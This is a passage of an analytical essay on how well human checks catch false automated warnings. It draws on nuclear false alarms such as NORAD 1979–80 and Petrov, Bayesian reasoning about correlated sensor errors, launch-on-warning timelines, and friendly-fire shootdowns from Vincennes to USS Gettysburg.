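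Operators still had the sensors to check. Brown described the checks in a report to Carter, which Brzezinski's military assistant, Odom, forwarded with a covering note (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). The warning satellites and their links were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working normally and had detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on NORAD's display. According to Brown, officials at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within 60 seconds that the indications did not fit a real mass attack, and the Threat Assessment Conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

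Other accounts give different times. Laslie (2020), writing as NORAD's deputy command historian in *The storied history of Cheyenne Mountain*, says that the test data ran for about three minutes and that NORAD took about eight minutes to become confident that no strategic attack was under way. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the same figures. But according to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack *was* under way.

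The headline is probably wrong. If NORAD had concluded that an attack was under way, the next step would have been a Missile Attack Conference with the president, and nobody convened one. Brown wrote that NORAD's staff began to notice inconsistencies after about a minute, so it is hard to see why they would have decided seven minutes later that the attack was real. The six- and eight-minute figures are easier to reconcile, because Brown timed the conference's evaluation from the first alarm, whereas the historians timed NORAD's own statement of confidence from the appearance of the test data. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that NORAD realised and corrected the mistake within three minutes, but that figure may be how long the data ran.

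Accounts also disagree about what the forces did. At least ten fighters took off, and so did the president's command plane, without the president. Forden reports that launch crews for land-based missiles received a preliminary warning. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that bomber crews went to their aircraft, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces. Brown's account deserves more weight on this point because he reported to the president within two weeks of the event. The State Department was less reliable. It told NATO allies that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, but the political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied accidents in the nuclear forces, found that there had been no such alert.

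Test data entered the live system twice more in March 1980, but officers found it much easier to identify. On 6 March, an operator at a ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position during a test and sent out simulated data as real. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), everyone concerned had received 72 hours' notice, a light at NORAD indicated that a test was running, and the users were already on an open voice line. They recognised the mistake immediately and no forces reacted. Knowing about the test gave them strong independent evidence that the data was simulated, which officers had lacked the previous November.

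### The call to Brzezinski

In the best-known story from these alarms, Brzezinski had much less to check. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later became defence secretary, recalled Brzezinski describing a call from Odom at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski knew that the president would have only three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and asked for confirmation before waking him. Odom called back and reported 2,200 missiles. A minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

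The National Security Archive's 2012 briefing book dates the call to 9 November 1979, but Forden puts that alarm shortly before 9 a.m. Kimball (2019) dates the call to 3 June 1980, which fits a call at around three o'clock much better. But Gates also mentioned exercise tapes, a detail from the November alarm, so the story may combine two events. If the call came at around three o'clock on 3 June, NORAD had already judged the information false. Brzezinski would have been deciding whether to wake the president over numbers that the officers at the command posts no longer believed. He had no sensor display of his own, so he could check the numbers only by asking for confirmation.

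### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of Serpukhov-15, the bunker where the Soviet Union monitored its warning satellites, when the system reported five missiles launched from American missile fields.

Forden traces the error to sunlight reflected from high clouds. The satellites viewed the Earth's edge so that clouds would be less likely to cause confusion, but that night the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up in a way that maximised the reflection. The system had begun operating only the previous year, and this may have been the first time the alignment had occurred.

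Petrov refused to pass the alert to his superiors because the reported attack was tiny. He told interviewers that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." His superiors had repeatedly taught him that an American attack would be massive and would try to overwhelm Soviet forces in a single strike.

Petrov's inference was better than a guess, since a small attack was less likely than a large one if the Americans planned as he had been taught. But it relied on an expectation about American strategy, and he had no independent evidence that the launches were false. Forden mentions no radar report or visual observation that Petrov could have compared with the satellite data. Radars could eventually have shown whether the launches were real, but any missiles from the American interior would first have had to climb above the radars' horizon. Waiting for that would have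 used up much of the roughly half-hour flight.

Petrov's reasoning would have misled him if the sunlight had produced hundreds of false launches, because that number would have matched what he had been trained to expect. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might then have launched its own missiles by mistake. The Soviet Union later put warning satellites into geostationary orbit, apparently to view the same missile fields from a second angle. A later officer could have checked an alarm against that second view.

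### When one sensor reports a missile

In October 1960, a new American warning radar in Greenland correctly detected echoes from the moon but reported them as a missile attack. People quickly recognised that the report was false. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon similarly misidentified a rocket body that was falling out of orbit. A memorandum written the same day records how the officers dealt with it.

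Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, describes joining a call about a missile warning at four in the morning. One of three radars on the West Coast indicated, with high confidence, that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The Pentagon's duty officer considered bringing Brzezinski and Brown into a higher-level conference, but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom found it chilling to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained. A few weeks earlier, another radar had also reported a track with high confidence, and it was accurately tracking a real object, but the object was space debris.

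Odom noted that the White House switchboard could have connected the president at once, but that the president would have had only uncertain data, and nobody could have made a confident decision from it. Waiting until the impact time had passed was a sensible way to check a warning of a single missile heading for the sea, but it would be useless in a large attack on the command posts.

In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired real missiles from near the Kuril Islands in training launches, and the area where one might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reports that the resulting conference ended after five minutes, once officers had determined that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. In this case, a few more minutes of tracking gave them the evidence they needed. SAC had changed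 its readiness two minutes before the conference began, and the president's command plane started to roll as the conference opened. Odom thought the officers might have avoided the conference but that calling it was prudent.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a large rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it to study the northern lights, but it resembled an American submarine missile that might explode high in the atmosphere and blind Russian radars before a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated his "nuclear football", the device that lets a Russian president follow events and speak to his military advisers. Forden infers that the device must have shown no massive attack following the rocket, because Russian satellites still monitored the American missile fields around the clock. The satellites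 could not identify the rocket, but they could show whether it was the start of an attack by land-based missiles, which was the most dangerous interpretation.

### Did the human part work?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system had worked in June 1980 because "the human part correctly evaluated" the false information and prevented any irrevocable reaction. They denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war and defended starting the bomber engines as prudent, noting that senior leaders would have had to make many further decisions before a nuclear strike.

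The same timeline supports a much less favourable reading, in which officers followed the checklists despite the evidence. On 3 June, they had sensor data showing no attack, and NORAD repeatedly told them there was none. They still opened one conference, escalated to another and launched a command aircraft. If everyone believed the displayed missiles were false, there was little reason to hold either conference. The procedures specified what to do when missiles appeared on a display, but apparently gave officers no simple way to declare that they did not trust the display and stop there. The second alert, on 6 June, is even harder to defend as an exercise of judgement.

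Each reading is partly right. The officers verified the warning quickly and well enough to prevent a nuclear response, but their judgement made little difference to the precautionary steps until the instructions changed. Those steps could also carry risks. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with their own, setting off a chain reaction. An unnamed defence official would not rule it out and hoped that the Soviet Union had similar safeguards.

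Senators Hart and Goldwater questioned whether training gave controllers the right balance between following checklists and using their judgement. Officers under extreme pressure need procedures thought through in advance, but nobody can write a checklist for every situation. The senators noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had decided that the data were wrong, and asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of stray data.

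Brown was more confident. He told Carter that human safeguards would catch all false alerts, whatever their cause. The incidents cannot support that claim, or even a rough success rate, because if officers had accepted a false warning and nuclear war had followed, there might be nobody left to record it. The record of successes is also incomplete. The public did not learn of the 28 May 1980 alarm until 2012, and much of what outsiders know about Petrov's decision comes from his own interviews.

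The known cases also happened in fairly favourable circumstances. Sagan argues that if the same false alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis, officials might have been more nervous and launched bombers or done worse. Brown also worried about the opposite mistake, and told Carter on 7 June that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause officers to ignore a real warning.

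## How much a human check can add

Whether an officer should believe a warning depends on how probable an attack was before the alarm and on how much the alarm ought to change that. Petrov considered both in 1983, though not with numbers. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the correct way to combine them. Its simplest form uses odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

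odds of attack after the alarm = odds of attack before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The odds before the alarm come from the base rate, the probability of an attack before anyone considers the alarm. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the alarm is during an attack than otherwise. An alarm with a ratio of 100 multiplies the odds of an attack by 100, and one with a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

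### One alarm and two alarms

These numbers are illustrative, since the real ones are secret or unknown. Suppose the chance that an attack is under way on any given occasion is one in a million. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one in a thousand occasions without one. Its likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.001, or 990. One alarm therefore raises the chance of an attack from one in a million to about one in a thousand, or 0.1%. Even with a sensor this good, the alarm is almost certainly false, because occasions without an attack vastly outnumber occasions with one.

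A second alarm from a sensor of the same quality multiplies the odds of an attack by another 990 if the two sensors' errors are independent. The chance of an attack then rises to about 50%.

If each occasion lasts ten minutes, there are about 53,000 of them in a year. Each sensor gives a false alarm about once a week, and an attack comes on average once in 19 years, which is a pessimistic assumption. Two independent sensors would also give a false alarm together about once in 19 years, so a double alarm is as likely to be false as real.

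Suppose instead that a tenth of the first sensor's false alarms also trigger the second, perhaps because both use the same software. The second alarm now has a likelihood ratio of only 9.9, and the chance of an attack after both alarms is about 1%. False double alarms would come about five times a year. Engineers who tested the sensors separately would not find this common-cause failure, because each sensor is exactly as accurate as before.

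| Evidence | Starting chance one in a million | Starting chance one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two alarms, independent errors | 50% | 99.9% |
| Two alarms, a tenth of false alarms shared | 1% | 91% |
| One alarm, independent second sensor detects nothing | 0.001% | 1% |

A shared fault matters much less when the sensors disagree. If the second sensor detects nothing, the odds of an attack fall about a hundredfold when the sensors are independent and about ninetyfold when they share a tenth of their false alarms. This helps explain why the lack of satellite and radar detections in June 1980 was such good evidence against an attack. But if missiles could come from anywhere in an area and the second sensor covers only three-quarters of it, the lack of a detection reduces the odds only about fourfold.

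### What the operator adds

If an operator sees only the machine's verdict, the operator's approval has a likelihood ratio of one. Such an operator might approve 95% of real alarms, but would also approve 95% of false ones, because nothing on the screen distinguishes them. A president who is told that an officer confirmed the warning should be no more confident than before. The operator could still prevent a disaster by refusing every single-sensor alarm, but engineers could write that rule into the software.

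Even a modest independent check adds more. Suppose operators can consult other evidence and therefore pass nine in ten real alarms and only one in ten false ones. When they pass an alarm from the first sensor, the chance of an attack rises from 0.1% to about 0.9%, which is still far from certain. When they reject one, the chance falls to about one in 9,000. The main benefit is that operators stop nine in ten false alarms, but they also stop one in ten real ones.

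Context such as a political crisis affects the base rate, which is the chance of attack that officers assume before an alarm. If they start from one in a thousand, a single alarm raises the chance to about 50%. That starting figure is extreme, since at ten minutes per occasion it implies an attack about once a week, but officers might believe it during the worst hours of a confrontation. If they were wrong, and the true starting chance was still one in a million, they would think a false alarm as likely as not to be real. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress requested, lists the international situation among the things that analysts consider in order to catch false warnings. In a crisis, considering it would instead make a false warning more believable.

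People may also count the same context twice. If NORAD has expressed high confidence partly because of a crisis, a president makes this mistake by treating the crisis as further evidence that the warning is real. Researchers call this correlation neglect, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models its consequences mathematically. In the model, a person and an AI system draw on a common pool of clues. When the person already has nearly all of the AI's clues, even a very accurate AI gives the person almost no new information.

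Amin and colleagues give a medical example with a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and each wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. One positive result means a 6.5% chance of disease, and two mean 83.1%, provided that the doctor and the AI relied on different evidence. They also show that the benefit of advice equals the value of its new information minus a penalty for using it badly. A perfectly rational person can never lose by receiving advice. Someone who treats overlapping evidence as separate can decide worse with the AI than without it, and when the overlap is high, the model shows that it is better to leave the decision to the person alone or to the AI alone. This theoretical result assumes bell-shaped errors, but the mistake it describes could be very large in missile warning. In the worked example, an officer who overlooked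 the shared fault would believe there was a 50% chance of an attack when the right answer was 1%.

In practice, officers cannot look these numbers up. Test launches give some idea of how often sensors detect a missile, but nobody has observed how sensors perform in a large nuclear attack, and nobody knows the base rate. The arithmetic is therefore more useful for comparing checks than for producing a figure to show a president.

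### Missed attacks and false alarms

Lowering a detector's alarm threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms. If the example sensor's readings with and without an attack both follow bell curves of the same width, lowering its threshold to catch 99.9% of attacks instead of 99% would raise its false-alarm rate from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. Each alarm would then be weaker evidence of an attack, because the likelihood ratio would drop from 990 to about 100.

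The best threshold depends on what people intend to do when the alarm sounds. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the standard formula from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise. In terms of costs, it becomes:

likelihood ratio needed to act = odds against an attack × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed attack)

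At the same one-in-a-million base rate, if sending troops to a shelter for nothing is a ten-thousandth as bad as leaving them exposed to a real attack, sheltering them requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 100. A single alarm is more than enough, even though it is probably false. If launching a nuclear retaliation by mistake is exactly as bad as failing to respond to a real attack, the required ratio is about a million, and two independent alarms fall just short of it. If a mistaken launch is ten times worse, the required ratio is ten million. The same data can therefore justify starting bomber engines while falling far short of justifying a launch.

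A machine that is rarely wrong also gives its operators little reason to stay alert. As Douer and Meyer explain, people who rely on an alert system turn to other tasks while it is silent and trust it to alert them when needed. That is usually sensible. In the example, the sensor would miss an attack about once in 1,900 years, so an operator who never looked beyond a quiet screen would almost certainly go a whole career without missing one. Operators also get less practice with false alarms as the machine improves. If there were only one a year, an operator who worked a quarter of all hours would face one about every four years.

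Improving the machine can still be worthwhile, because fewer errors then reach the operator. But a warning centre can't assume that someone who works with a nearly faultless machine will be ready for its next fault. Drills could replace some of the practice that operators lose when faults are rare, though designers can only simulate faults they have thought of.

### Measuring a person's contribution

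Likelihood ratios measure how good the operator's evidence is. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure something else, which is how far the outcome depends on the person at all. They call this causal responsibility, and keep it separate from legal or moral blame. For a system that classifies events and leaves the final action to a person, their formula is:

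Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the action taken, and Y is the machine's classification. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has zero. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains about the action once the machine's classification is known. The person's share is 0 if the classification determines the action and 1 if the two are unrelated.

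Suppose the machine reports an attack in half of a long series of exercises. An operator who always agrees with it scores 0. One who reverses its verdict at random in one case in a hundred scores 8%, and one who does so in one case in ten scores 47%. An operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin scores 100%. The measure therefore detects rubber-stamping, but it doesn't distinguish good judgement from arbitrary interference. A high score shows that somebody influenced the outcome, but not whether they had evidence for their decisions.

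Douer and Meyer then calculate how much an ideally rational person would contribute to a decision to engage a target if the person and the machine observed different, uncorrelated features of it. The person's contribution depends mainly on how well each can tell targets from other objects. When the machine is more than twice as good as the person at this, the person's share drops below 20%, and when it is three times as good, the share is close to zero. They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

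In their model, when the machine was three times as good as the person but the two wanted very different amounts of evidence before acting, the person's share rose from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. A person who fears a mistaken attack much more than the machine's designers did ought to rely on it less, even if that person is worse at detecting attacks. This is a reasonable argument for keeping people in nuclear warning, but only if they have some evidence of their own to weigh.

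The model produces the same score whether a person must approve an action or can only stop it, because it leaves out time, as Douer and Meyer acknowledge. If the operator is slow, the action is delayed when approval is required but goes ahead when the operator has only a veto. The scores are also averages over many cases. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) later applied the approach to single past events. It finds that the person contributes more when their own observations on that occasion were informative, as the direct sensor data were in June 1980.

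Real people do not follow the ideal closely. Douer and Meyer (2019) asked 60 students to act as factory inspectors and judge whether items were defective from the length of a rectangle. A red or green light showed how a machine had classified each item. Some students had an easy version of the task and others a hard one, and each student worked with both a poor machine and a good one. Students with the hard version and the good machine should have contributed 12% to the decisions, but they contributed 46%. They and the machine together did worse than the machine would have done alone.

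Students with the easy version did better. When they worked with the good machine, which was as accurate as they were, the pair outperformed either one alone, though by less than was possible. The human check helped when people could see something useful for themselves and did harm when they intervened without seeing anything useful. The factory task was easier than missile warning in two ways. Two in five of the items were defective, and the students learned after every decision whether they had been right.

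### Thirty minutes, less the procedure

Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, estimated how American procedures would use up the roughly 30-minute flight time of a Russian land-based missile if the president decided to launch before the warheads arrived.

| Minutes after launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missiles |
| 4 | Warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command report no, medium or high confidence |
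| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and call advisers |
| 9–10 | Strategic Command's commander briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles and the teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president chooses an option and proves his or her identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon sends the launch order |
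| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and send the launch signals |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

The president has about seven minutes out of 30. The first briefing comes before the radars detect anything, so it relies on infrared data alone. If radar confirmation arrives in minute 10, the president has seven minutes to consider a confirmed warning, but only two if it arrives in minute 15. The two-minute figure is close to the estimate of "at best 2-3 minutes" to weigh the options from NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear risks.

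Operators have about three minutes between the first detection and their first statement of confidence. In that time they can look at sensor status, compare the processed count with the direct sensor data, ask whether a test is running and telephone a radar site. NORAD reported all clear that quickly in June 1980, but the evaluation in November 1979 took about twice as long. By then, on Blair's timetable, staff could already be calling the president. Later, operators can also compare the radar tracks with the satellite data, but there is no time for a long intelligence assessment.

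The steps after the president's decision do not test whether the warning was correct. Launch crews use codes to check that an order is genuine, but they have no way to check whether the attack is real. Even the code check depends on people higher in the chain of command sending the right message. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

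Advisers might catch a mistake, but Blair notes that they sometimes fail to join the call in time, and that they only listen unless the president asks for their views. He also describes Strategic Command, which briefs the president on how to respond, as increasingly central to assessing an attack and notifying the president. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the jobs of warning and advising separate. Combining them makes it more likely that one commander's early misjudgement will shape both.

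Submarine-launched missiles could arrive much sooner. Hart and Goldwater gave no public figure for their flight time, but warned that the missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts. In Blair's timeline the decision comes at 17 minutes, so any missile that reached Washington sooner would land before it. Blair also thought stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast would probably escape detection, in which case there would be no warning to verify.

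Chambers and colleagues object that this kind of timeline makes a launch look like the natural end of the process. In their account, the president and advisers would go back and forth between assessing the situation and developing options, and the president could always decide to wait. The president does have that authority, but everyone on the call would know that waiting past about minute 17 means giving up the option the procedure exists to preserve.

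### Launching before the warheads arrive

Launch on warning means firing land-based missiles after sensors report an attack but before enemy warheads destroy them. Submarines at sea do not face the same deadline. In Blair's timeline, they begin firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first warheads have already exploded. The pressure to decide within minutes comes from the vulnerability of missiles in fixed silos and of the people who would give the order.

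A 1968 Strategic Air Command history, published by the National Security Archive (2019), called a "fire on warning doctrine" the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at American silos. During the Carter and Reagan administrations, planners added launch on warning and launch under attack to the nuclear war plan. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010) surveys the later dispute, in which critics accused both the United States and Russia of relying on launch on warning in practice, whatever their stated policies.

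Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, argued for removing the option to launch on warning, along with the first use of nuclear weapons. He wanted a command system that could survive an attack, so that a president could retaliate afterwards instead of having to guess whether a warning was real. Waiting reduces the risk of responding to a false alarm, because each extra minute may bring evidence from another sensor, and once warheads have exploded there is hardly anything left to verify. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) points out that a president cannot reverse the decision after the missiles have been launched.

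Chambers and colleagues recommend keeping the option of a prompt launch. They argue that it makes an attack on American missiles less tempting, because an attacker who knew the missiles would stay in their silos could be more confident of destroying them. They also endorse a 2010 government review which concluded that taking missiles off alert could make a crisis more dangerous, because an enemy would have a reason to strike before the missiles were ready again. They consider the risk of launching on a false warning extremely low, since officers identified every past false alarm before it reached a presidential decision. They worry more about hasty decisions during a real war. They also worry that a president might hesitate over a true warning and lose the chance to limit further strikes. They based these judgements on 33 interviews, a workshop and two table-top exercises, and describe many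 of their conclusions as subjective.

The argument that the forces might not survive is the weaker part of their case, partly because they concede that submarines on patrol are highly survivable, that American policy is not to rely on launching on warning, and that a small attack on the silos would leave hundreds of missiles intact. Only a massive attack would create strong pressure to launch. But the screens showed a massive attack during the false alarm of November 1979, so the pressure would be greatest in response to a kind of false alarm that has already happened.

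The argument about commanders is harder to answer. Surviving submarines can't retaliate unless someone with authority survives and can reach them, and the Carnegie Endowment expects that it would be very difficult to get a usable decision from a successor if the president died before acting. Chambers and colleagues consider an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat to decision time. Still, this danger is mainly a reason to protect successors and communications, which they and Blair both want. It would justify launching on a few minutes of sensor data only if that protection were impossible.

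The disagreement about deterrence may never be settled, because nobody can observe the attacks that an enemy decided not to make. As a compromise, a president could privately decide not to launch on warning but keep the missiles ready. Chambers and colleagues mention an internal policy change as a possible form of restraint, though they do not recommend it. An enemy would still have to fear a prompt launch, and an operator who doubted a warning would have time to find out more. But the president could easily abandon a private decision in minute 10, with a commander on the line describing an attack that would reach the silos in less than 20 minutes.

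## When crews and analysts acted on wrong information

In every known nuclear false alarm, officers rejected the warning before anyone launched a weapon, but air-defence crews and intelligence analysts have sometimes accepted false warnings. Official inquiries into several of these cases reconstructed what the crews and analysts saw and could have checked.

A mistaken decision of this kind can begin when software draws a wrong conclusion from sound data, when people misread a correct display, or when the machine works as designed on data that is wrong or out of date. A second look at the screen will catch a misreading but neither of the other two errors.

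### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. Seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down, killing about 290 people.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a radar and weapon-control system that recorded what its sensors detected and what each console displayed. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares these recordings with the crew's testimony. The recordings show the airliner staying in its air corridor, transmitting a civilian code and climbing steadily to 13,500 feet. The crew told Captain William Rogers that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter that had left the corridor and was descending towards his ship at increasing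 speed.

The F-14 label came from the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded radio query to an aircraft and reads the reply. An operator received, only once, a military code that Iranian F-14s were known to use. The operator had set the equipment to listen at the distance of the airport, and that setting did not follow the airliner as it flew away, so the reply may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

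One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, and a sailor looked for it in the airline timetable. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the navy's history office, the sailor reported that no flight was scheduled. The room was dark, the airliner had left 27 minutes late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones. The crew were right to look for independent evidence, but because flights can run late, not finding one in a timetable is only weak evidence that an aircraft is not an airliner.

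The altitude was much easier to check. In the last half-minute before Rogers decided to fire, a petty officer reported over the internal circuit that the aircraft was descending, although his own console should have shown it climbing. The air-warfare officer beside Rogers passed this on as fact. He could have caught the error by looking at the read-out in front of him, but he told investigators that he trusted the people making the reports. Rogers was watching large screens that could not display altitude in real time. Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently.

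Aegis may have contributed to the misreading. Cox explains that Rogers asked about the aircraft by its original track number, 4474, and was told that it was descending. By then, the computer had changed the airliner's number to 4131 and given 4474 to an American jet, which was descending as it approached a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry for Central Command, preferred the explanation that a tired and frightened operator saw what he expected to see. Both explanations could be right, since the confusion over track numbers could have led to a belief that stress then sustained.

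Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, and argued that nobody can double-check every piece of data in a battle. He also pointed out that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. The correct altitude would indeed not have proved the aircraft harmless, because it was still heading for the ship and had not answered any warnings. But Rogers had already held his fire at 20 miles because the ship detected no radar emissions from the supposed fighter. A second piece of evidence against the belief that the aircraft was an F-14 might have made him wait again.

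The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, had also received the F-14 label. Her captain, Commander David Carlson, tested it by pointing his missile-guidance radar at the aircraft. A fighter pilot would probably have reacted, but this aircraft did not. It was also climbing gradually and emitting no fighter radar signals, so Carlson correctly concluded that it was an airliner. He did not tell Vincennes because he assumed that the more advanced ship had better information. His check met every condition for verification except that its result never reached the person who was about to fire.

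### Two Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The battery's crew correctly read a display that had misidentified the aircraft. MIT Technology Review explains that Patriot computers present their conclusions as icons on a screen. The Tornado's icon indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, heading straight for the crew.

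The computer wrongly classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the computer's criteria were drawn from anti-radiation missiles all over the world and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land could meet them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

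The crew did check by querying the aircraft's IFF, but they received no reply because the Tornado's equipment had failed, probably through a power fault that gave no warning in the cockpit. They were in effect counting the same evidence twice, because the computer was already using the lack of an IFF reply as one of its reasons for classifying the aircraft as a missile. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board considered this a contributory factor, although a power failure might have disabled that mode too.

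The crew had about a minute to decide, and could have used more of it to see whether the computer reclassified the Tornado. The board found that it probably would have done so as the aircraft's flight path changed. But waiting would have put the crew's lives at risk if the first classification was right, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They could not easily consult anyone else, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The American investigation found that they had followed the rules and fired in what it called "perceived self-defense".

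Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to the official summary, as quoted in a news story on the AI Incident Database, a battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a coordination centre, which then designated the flight path as a missile track. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that two batteries reported the same missile, which the summary does not explain. The centre's staff would have had good reason to treat the second report as confirmation. But both reports came from the same type of radar running the same kind of software, so both errors may have had the same cause.

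The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles along with the nine real ones. According to the board, Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to heavy missile attacks, and the operators' trust in it was poorly suited to airspace with so many friendly aircraft.

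The board wanted operators to have more control, but that would have helped only if they could also judge what was in the air. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing in which the army admitted that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else had "atrophied".

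### Flight PS752, 2020

In January 2020, a few hours after the Buckley crew tracked Iran's missiles towards Iraq, Iranian air-defence crews were expecting the United States to hit back. Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 began its take-off from Tehran at 06:11. According to FlightGlobal, an Iranian unit fired the first of two missiles at it shortly before 06:15. All 176 people on board died.

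The unit had detected a real aircraft but had its direction wrong. Janes (2020) summarises an Iranian report which found that the crew had moved their mobile launcher without realigning it with north. Canada's forensic team, in *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, also considers a misalignment likely and estimates it at 105 degrees. This would have made an airliner approaching from the airport in the southeast seem to come from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. The fault was in the computer's input, a heading that was no longer correct, so the operator could not have found it by studying the display.

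He could have found the error by comparing the display with something whose position he knew. Airliners leaving a large airport work well for this, because if the display shows a routine departure where there is no airport, the launcher must be misaligned. Accounts differ on whether he had time. The Canadian team thinks the unit had probably been operational for much of the six hours since it arrived, and that someone should have noticed the misalignment. Iran says the unit came off standby only about four minutes before PS752 began its take-off.

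The operator could also have asked the coordination centre, which had cleared the flight. Janes reports that the unit tried to notify the centre within 30 seconds of detecting the aircraft, but the message apparently never arrived. The Canadian team suggests that the communications system or the staff may have been overloaded. Iranian rules required the operator to get approval before firing, and he fired without it. If he had treated silence as a refusal, as the rules implied, he would not have shot down the airliner.

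### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Thirty-six years after the loss of Flight 655, the crew of another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, made a similar mistake. On 22 December 2024, they shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, then narrowly missed a second. Both men in the first jet ejected and survived. The Houthi movement in Yemen had fired drones and missiles at the ships earlier that night.

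Gettysburg's computer had not identified the jets, and the ship's screens displayed them as "unknown". The team in the combat information centre mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles, according to the navy's inquiry, which is quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

They did so partly because they misread the absence of a friendly marker on the screen. The ship's IFF would normally have identified the jets as friendly, but it had malfunctioned. A new shift had just taken over and, as The Washington Times (2025) reports, did not know about the fault. An aircraft with no friendly marker would look suspicious to anyone who thought the IFF was working, but with the IFF broken, the missing marker meant very little. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that Link 16, the data network through which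 ships and aircraft exchange their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. It also reports that observers on Gettysburg thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed.

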